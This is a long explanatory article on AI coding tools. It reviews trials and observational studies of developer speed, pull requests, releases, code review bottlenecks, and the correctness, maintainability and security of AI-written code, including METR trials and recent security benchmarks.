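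Familiarity with the code probably also matters. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well and could do from memory, though the trial was too small to settle such comparisons. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) estimated that AI had saved him three hours. Another said of code he maintained that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". The evidence on general experience is mixed. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among newer and more junior staff at Microsoft, while Paradis and colleagues saw a slight, non-significant tendency for senior engineers at Google to gain more. But seniority is not the same as familiarity, and even the senior engineers in the Google experiment were new to the code.

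If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, 26% more pull requests a week means about 21% less time on each. Cui and colleagues argue that conventions within a company keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. Becker and colleagues object that AI can lead people to divide their work differently or write longer code for the same result. In their own study, developers wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast size of the task when they could use AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

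### The follow-up from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The procedure was much the same, but the pay dropped to $50 an hour.

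Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR still believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because of the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

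Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, so the people who expected the most from it were the most likely to refuse to join. Participants also chose which tasks to submit before each was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these. If developers abandon the most laborious of these tasks, the average time for the rest falls and AI's measured advantage shrinks.

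Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the tasks developers submit, but the confidence interval doesn't account for the tasks they kept back.

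METR's argument relies on developers knowing where AI helps. If they don't, losing the tasks they withheld would hardly matter. Developers badly misjudged the overall saving in METR's first trial, but they seem to be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help. In that trial, AI caused no slowdown on the tasks for which developers had forecast the largest savings, a third or more. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found something similar in the newer data. AI saved an estimated 12% on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, compared with 6% overall. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap, so the true difference may be smaller.

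TFD also tried assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough guess, and tasks that shrink from 20 hours to two would raise the figure further. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. It also accepts that cutting participants' pay probably discouraged some people from taking part, though it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

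The problem is hard to avoid through study design. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, which might persuade developers to accept random assignment. Researchers could also set the tasks, but they would lose the realism of having developers bring their own work. If researchers randomized developers instead of tasks, nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but half of the participants would have to give up AI entirely, and even more enthusiasts would stay away.

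### When time on a task stops meaning much

Even a trial with no missing tasks would measure a proxy. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and spends another five checking the result. The task would have taken 45 minutes by hand. With the agent, it takes 50 minutes from start to finish, 11% longer, but only ten minutes of the developer's attention, 78% less. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they found it hard to report their time because they worked on other things while agents ran.

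Some also said the finished work differed, for example in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. A comparison of times shows no gain if a task takes equally long but comes with better tests, and a large gain if it takes half as long because the developer skipped the tests.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of "uplift": on the tasks people would have done before AI, on the tasks they choose once they have it, and in the value of what they produce. METR calculates each of the first two by dividing the time a fixed list of tasks takes without AI by the time it takes with AI, and only the list differs.

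Suppose a developer used to fix ten bugs in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. With AI, each fix takes 3.2 hours, so ten take 32. The developer spends the remaining eight hours building eight dashboards, at one hour each, and each is worth half as much as a bug fix. Without AI, each dashboard would have taken ten hours, and nobody would have bothered to build it.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
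|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 40 hours ÷ 32 hours | 1.25 times |
| New tasks | (40 + 80) hours ÷ 40 hours | 3 times |
| Value | (10 + 4) ÷ 10 | 1.4 times |

All three figures are correct, and a developer who says "AI makes me three times faster" could be telling the truth while producing 40% more value. METR suspects that its trial tasks fell between the old and the new kind, because developers chose them when they already had AI but knew they might have to work without it.

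### How far to trust self-reports

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. We would expect such a gap if people spend some of the time they save on less valuable work.

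METR has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The answers to two of its questions about value should have roughly matched but didn't. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though that knowledge might also have made them too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

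Researchers also can't correct such answers by subtracting a fixed amount. METR's developers overestimated the saving by about 40 percentage points, but the freelancers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues underestimated it. Those who had used Copilot guessed that it had made them 35% more productive, when it had cut the average time by 56%. Freelancers who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot also guessed 35%, on average. In METR's first trial, the developers' estimate of the saving fell only from 24% to 20% after months of work with AI. In both studies, people's estimates seem to have reflected their expectations of the tool more than their results with it.

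METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies, where trials are hard to run. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than users do. But it gives self-reports little weight as a measure of the size of a speedup. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because accurate answers are hard to get.

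Another approach is to work backwards from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, put this figure into several economic models of research, in which coding is only part of the job, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation doesn't rely on how fast developers feel, but it assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

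## How much of the extra code becomes finished software?

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per day counts merged code, not all of which reaches customers. Several large studies in 2026 measured what happened after code was merged, using releases, completed tasks and app downloads. None of them assigned AI at random, so each relies on the assumption that the people or companies that adopted AI would otherwise have carried on much as before.

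### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task unsupervised and return a pull request.

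Demirer and colleagues dated adoption from the traces that tools leave in public projects. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first edit to such a file is a good sign of when they started using the tool. For Copilot, the researchers instead used confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They disclose that two of them are paid research consultants for the company.

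The study matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but who, exactly one year before the adoption date, had opened a pull request and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. For example, someone who took up Claude Code in mid-June 2025 might be paired with someone who was busy in mid-June 2024. The match required a pull request on that date because people tend to try new tools when they are already working hard. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI, or with the less active developers who still had not taken it up.

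The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's own earlier average.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
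| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

The paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are cumulative. They add up estimates from different groups, users who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and users who adopted agents in 2025. Interactive agents alone led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The 741% increase in lines is therefore comparable with the 20% increase in releases, not the cumulative 30%.

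All these percentages are averages across people, so they are larger than the change in total output. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made about 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had made about 21 a week. Weighting each group by its earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with the average of 109%.

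The lines and releases figures also cover different people. Most developers had made no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers could not calculate a percentage change for them. For interactive agents, the lines figure is based on about 119,000 adoptions and the releases figure on about 14,000. If people who publish releases are more active, some of the fall from 741% to 20% could come from this difference in samples. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline when they estimated the effects separately for ten bands of earlier activity, so the difference in samples probably explains only a small part of the fall.

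The release effect was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers can't tell whether Claude Code was better or attracted different developers.

Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI to check whether adopters were just entering a busy period. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a burst of activity that soon faded. Developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits months later. Even if busy periods caused that entire increase, they would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase for interactive agents. The estimate for autocomplete is also consistent with the randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues.

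Agents were not randomly assigned, so some people may have adopted one because they were about to start something ambitious. They would have written more code anyway, long before they had anything to release. This would exaggerate the effect on code and make the drop between code and releases look steeper than it is.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether the extra software reached anyone. New apps in Apple's App Store numbered between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, then climbed to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, but have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

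The researchers added up the ratings (on Apple's store) or downloads (on Google's and Chrome's) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed flat on the two phone stores and fell on Chrome's, where they had already been falling. If the number of new apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets half as much use.

The share of new apps with almost no audience also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On Chrome's store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps don't suit people's tastes better, since apps that did would find at least a modest audience. The Chrome figures support this fairly well. The Apple figures are weaker evidence because most people never rate an app. An app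 with a few hundred satisfied users could easily have fewer than ten ratings.

The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor, or good but hard to find among so many others. Three months is a short time for an app to find its users, and the stores leave out software that companies write for themselves. The store figures are also only trends over time, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI.

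### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues use a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input limits total output, to explain why releases increase less than code does. Someone has to decide what the code should do, review it, fit it into the rest of the program and prepare the release. If AI multiplies the code but people have no more time for this work, most of the extra code is of little use.

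The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is 1 or more, enough extra code could raise output to any level, even if human effort stayed the same. If it is below 1, human effort sets a ceiling on output. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is closer to zero than to 1.

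Here is a single stage with that elasticity, using equal weights for illustration. U is the amount of code coming in, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25:

output = (0.5U^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

| Code (U) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8.41 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8.41 | 2 | 2.51 |

In this example, a 741% rise in code, to 8.41 times the original amount, raises output by about 26%, and most of that gain comes from the first doubling of code. An unlimited supply of code would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that gain. Once code is this plentiful, doubling human effort almost doubles output.

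Demirer and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to their data that gives the incoming work a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and they apply it five times, from lines to files and eventually to releases. For autocomplete's 228% more code, the formula gives about 9% more releases, close to the 10% they observed. Unlimited code would give about 9.5%. Interactive agents were followed by 20% more releases, about twice that limit, so in this model they must do more than write code. Demirer and colleagues think the agents also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer.

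The model's close fit to the autocomplete figures is weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose its weight and elasticity to match those figures. They call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified how software is produced. The model also holds human effort fixed at every later stage, although a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time reviewing.

Part of the pattern might come from long-winded code rather than a bottleneck. Agents tend to write more code than a task needs, and if an agent uses 300 lines where a person would have used 100, the line count triples without adding any software that later stages could delay. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files, but point out that it can't explain why commits rose by 109% and releases by only 20%, since code length doesn't directly affect either count.

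### Do companies finish more work?

Many developers on GitHub are hobbyists or occasional contributors, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The records link code on GitHub to issues in Jira, a program companies use to list work to be done. A company marks an issue as resolved once its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a closer measure of finished work than merged pull requests.

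Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. In the August 2026 version of the paper, coding agents led to 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The same was broadly true of larger projects made up of many issues. Counting issues would understate the gain if they had become bigger, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

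The technology news site Slashdot (2026) reported that companies were not shipping more software, under the headline *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software*. That claim was too strong even in August, because an increase of up to 12% was still possible. Chen and Stratton have since updated the paper, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new figures.

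| Effect of coding agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Records run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, at most 12% | 14% more, borderline significance |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper bound in the August version. The cause isn't clear, because agents improved a great deal between March and August, companies had more time to get used to them, and the set of companies changed. Resolved issues still rose less than lines of code, by about a third as much in percentage terms.

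Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the November figures that Woodruff reports, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer and produced 39% more comments. Companies responded by putting an estimated 23% less labor into coding and 43% more into review. The weak-link calculation leaves out this kind of shift. Companies can't easily speed up review by lending a team more programmers, because 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

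Reviews could take longer because there is more code to read or because the code is worse. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request although pull requests had not grown. If so, the volume of code can't fully explain the longer reviews, and hiring reviewers would solve only part of the problem.

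The article also raises a rival explanation, that companies tightened their approval rules after outages. One of the 21 people whom Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code, after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would slow review even if the code later became excellent. At this company, the delay is still an indirect effect of AI, which managers could reverse by changing the rule. If other companies tightened their rules for unrelated reasons at about the time they bought agents, the study would wrongly attribute the delay to AI. One interview doesn't show how common either case is.

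More generally, companies chose when to adopt agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal checks, security approval and pilot schemes took, which had little to do with how fast a company was growing. That is plausible, but a company may well buy agents as part of a wider reorganization that also changes how it divides work into Jira issues. All the companies use Jellyfish to monitor their engineers, and Woodruff suspects that such companies are more disciplined than most.

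### Are the extra pull requests real work?

The number of pull requests rose in all these studies, and many companies track it. The increase would mean little if developers were splitting the same work into smaller pull requests or choosing easier tasks.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, where all three researchers work. They compared each engineer's weeks with and without Copilot over 43 weeks in 2025, so differences in skill between engineers could not affect the result. They also adjusted for the hours each person spent in coding tools and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest use, with at least 165 suggestions, prompts and acceptances, than in weeks without Copilot. They completed 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 21% more in weeks of light use.

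The increase was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, at 70% in the heaviest weeks, which suggests that engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Excluding changes that touched only documentation or configuration files raised the estimate to 58%. Busy weeks for whole teams don't seem to explain the increase, since an engineer's use of Copilot predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates. Using Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel or Teams predicted almost no change in pull requests, so the result doesn't seem to come from general enthusiasm for AI.

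It remains unclear why an engineer used Copilot more in one week than in another. Heilman and colleagues have to assume that, after adjusting for working time, nothing else raises both Copilot use and pull requests. They acknowledge that they can't test this directly, and that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could violate the assumption. The type of work could also violate it. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing a new feature will see many Copilot suggestions, while one who spends 20 hours hunting for an obscure bug will see few. The first engineer will probably also finish more pull requests, with or without Copilot.

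Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that the engineers weren't neglecting reviews to write more code. It could equally mean that those were simply productive weeks.

The pull request count, which researchers chose as a measure at Microsoft, was an official target at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person. The paper analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each, compared with 21.2 in early 2025.

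A public target invites gaming, so He and colleagues looked for four signs of it.

- If people were merely responding to pressure, the count should have jumped soon after the announcement. It barely moved then, and rose when each developer began using AI.
- If they were splitting their work, pull requests should have shrunk. The median size grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of files in each stayed the same.
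- If they were padding the count with routine chores, maintenance should have grown fastest. New features and bug fixes grew faster.
- If they were just working longer, they should have been active on many more days. They gained about one day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase.

A rise in median pull request size doesn't rule out that developers are splitting their work into more pull requests, because AI code tends to be longer. Suppose a task that used to take one pull request of 35 lines now takes 122 lines. A developer could split it into two pull requests of 61 lines each, which would double the count and still raise the median size. The number of files per pull request is better evidence against splitting, since longer code doesn't necessarily touch more files.

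The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous. The number per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, growing faster than the number of features. If some of those fixes repaired faults in new AI code, the company counted one pull request for the fault and another for the repair. The researchers had no records showing whether this happened. However, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

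The developers also chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues estimate that adopting it and continuing to use it raised a developer's count to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once in early 2026. Some of that could be due to better models or automated reviewers, and some to causes unrelated to AI, so the researchers put AI's overall effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. An especially eager developer might also have started using AI and changed their working habits in the same month, and none of these methods could separate the two effects.

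### What the target left out

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The company coped largely by using AI to review them. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get a human approval without any comment.

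So a merge in April 2026 involved much less human checking than one in early 2025, but both counted equally toward the target. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers at most companies were taking longer and writing more comments. A company facing the same increase in code can let the review queue grow or merge more code with less checking, but only the second choice helps it reach a target for merged pull requests.

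Less checking might be harmless if the code is good. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but He and colleagues don't treat that as proof that quality didn't decline.

The target also didn't account for the cost of the extra pull requests. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. These figures exclude other AI tools and engineers' time. He and colleagues recommend pairing any output target with targets for how many changes humans review and how thoroughly.

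### Could the gap still close?

One reply to these findings is that it is too early to judge. From the 1970s to the 1990s, companies bought computers but economists couldn't find much benefit in the productivity figures. The gains came after companies had reorganized work around the computers. He and colleagues think something similar is happening with AI. In their data, developers gained about 12% when they first adopted it and more as they used it more, though productive developers may simply use it more. Jellyfish, which has an interest in the success of AI tools, suggests engineers may also be spending the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, which wouldn't appear as new features.

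The higher estimate for resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's update fits this reply. But the history of computers doesn't show how long the delay should be this time, and a prediction of eventual gains is hard to refute unless it includes a date. A fairer test would be whether the companies that adopted agents first increase their lead in resolved issues each year.

Another reply is that AI can take over the bottlenecks as well. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. His data offer some support, since agents raised pull requests and releases by more than extra code alone would account for in the model. In a simulation that Woodruff describes, Chen and Stratton project that software output will be 58% higher by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341% higher if review speeds up as fast as coding.

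Speeding up coding may expose bottlenecks in other steps. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, review and security now did. It also cites the company CircleCI's records of 28 million automated build and test runs, which showed a lot of activity on unfinished branches while the amount reaching the main version of the code was flat or falling.

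It is also easy to speed up approval without improving review. A company can help reviewers understand changes sooner, with smaller pull requests and better tests, or it can let software approve more changes automatically. Woodruff points out that both reduce the time to approval, and that the company may not find out for months which kind of improvement it has made. Time to approval is therefore a poor proxy for better review unless someone also checks a sample of the approved code.

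The later measures may also understate the gain, because releases differ greatly in value. A release may correct a spelling mistake or add a long-awaited feature. Many projects also release on a schedule. A team that releases monthly makes 12 releases a year whether each contains 10 improvements or 30, so AI could triple its useful output without changing the count. Release counts can also overstate the gain if agents make releases so easy to prepare that developers publish trivial ones more often.

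Chen and Stratton partly answer this objection for work inside companies by checking the size of issues, but predicted hours of work don't measure value to a customer. Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring that value by using downloads and ratings. However, people can download an app and never open it, and a program that three hospitals depend on may be worth more than a game with a million players.

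## Is accepted code correct, maintainable and secure?

Counts of pull requests and releases don't measure the quality of the code. Suppose an agent writes a web page where customers can download their invoices, and a developer accepts it. If the page shows wrong totals, tests that check the totals would catch the error, but they would miss other problems. The page may duplicate code that the project already has, so that a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a project) would send it back. Its code may be so tangled that the next developer needs two days to add a second currency. It may also let anyone read a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the web address.

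### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a task as solved if the code passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review agents' solutions as they would any pull request, without telling them whether a person or a model had written the code. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

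Of the 95 tasks in the sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Across the five models, 56% of solutions passed, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%.

Some of this gap reflects how much maintainers' judgments vary. METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This reduces the average gap between tests and maintainers from 35 percentage points to 24. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because some maintainers may have accepted human solutions because they recognized them.

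The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed:

- It didn't fix the reported problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- It worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing solutions faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality.

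These changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. METR's staff had earlier made a similar comparison on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, but they reviewed the code themselves and used only one model. In both cases the maintainers' standard is stricter than the tests, but this doesn't show that agents can't meet it. The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a rejected pull request. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

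Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions to 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid solution for only one of the issues.

### Early experiments on security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, mostly students, attempted five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a string and adding a name to a database. A random 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe that their solutions were secure, so developers' confidence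 would have been a misleading measure of security.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found much less reason for concern. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and a randomly chosen half had autocomplete from a Codex model. Three researchers searched the code for security bugs by hand. Students with AI had slightly fewer severe bugs per line, and a statistical test indicated that their rate was at most 10% higher than the other students' rate.

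| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe security bugs in them | 290 | 451 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |

The security result depends on how bugs are counted. Students with AI had fewer severe bugs per line but 6% more per function, and 56% more in total because they finished more functions. Bugs per line is a reasonable measure for judging the assistant. But an attacker needs only one bug, so a company whose developers produce far more code with AI should also care about the total.

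Perry and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two studies differ. Sandoval and colleagues used a less powerful model with fixed settings and tested only C. Perry and colleagues' own C task also gave mixed results. The kind of mistake probably matters too. Memory errors in C are easy for anyone to make, and in *Lost at C* the students with AI wrote about 60% of their code and 63% of the bugs themselves, so the model's lines were about as buggy as theirs. Encryption and database queries carry particular dangers that a programmer has to know about to avoid. A programmer who doesn't know about them might learn while looking up how to do the task, but can skip the research if an assistant supplies code that works.

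The overconfidence may not be limited to students. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared 44 professional developers' work with and without Copilot. The developers produced more working code with Copilot, but it gave only limited help with security. Although the researchers had told them that security would count, few considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure.

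### Agents whose code works but is insecure

Newer benchmarks test whether the same code both works and is secure. *MACGen* (2026) describes two from 2025. CWEval runs ordinary tests along with tests that try to trigger a known type of weakness. BaxBench has a model write the complete server side of an application, then attacks it with exploits written by experts. Code has to pass both kinds of test, because a program that does nothing could pass the security tests.

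In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to six recent agents. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability: rewriting a function, a file and a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

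The agents' code worked on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack on only 25% of tasks, and the worst did so on 16%. The researchers also gave four of the agents one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
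|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 88% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89% | 22% | 92% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 21% | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 18% | 70% | 19% |

For three of the agents, the reminder greatly improved security and hardly changed how often the code worked. Functional tests alone would have shown almost no difference between the two prompts.

In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a fault with corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded text with a function that lets the text create arbitrary objects in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of that function and passed all the tests. More functional testing would probably not have revealed this flaw, since the importer worked.

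Security also depended heavily on the type of weakness. The agents succeeded on 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, but on less than 1% where it was exposing private information. A careful programmer checks the length of a list out of habit, but deciding which data a page should withhold requires thinking about who will use the page, and the description didn't tell the agent that. The reminder hardly helped with this either.

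Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where a serious mistake was possible, and favored complicated ones, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all AI code is insecure. Human developers had also made the mistake in every case, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents are worse than people. However, the tests cover only one known vulnerability per task, and code that passes could contain others.

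Some agents seem to have reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory. Existing code may also steer them toward it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code more often when it rebuilt a large part of a project (nearly a third of the time) than when it filled in a single function. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) likewise argues that the security of the surrounding code affects what agents write, and that a model's growing ability to complete tasks is separate from the security of its code.

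### Is code written with AI harder to change?

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared changes in these projects over time with changes in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the increase had disappeared after two months.

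The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% on average. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. The amount of duplicated code didn't change significantly.

Much of this increase came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for project size and past activity in another model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That is still evidence that code written with Cursor was harder to follow, but much weaker evidence than a 42% increase would be. They also estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain in speed, so they doubt that complexity fully explains why the gain disappeared. They think many developers may have become frustrated and stopped using Cursor.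 *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern after projects adopted coding agents, with warnings up about 18% and complexity up by around a third even where the gain in speed faded.

Complexity scores are supposed to predict how hard the next developer will find the code to work with. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues measured that difficulty directly with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. Others then had to extend one of these finished versions, assigned at random, without AI.

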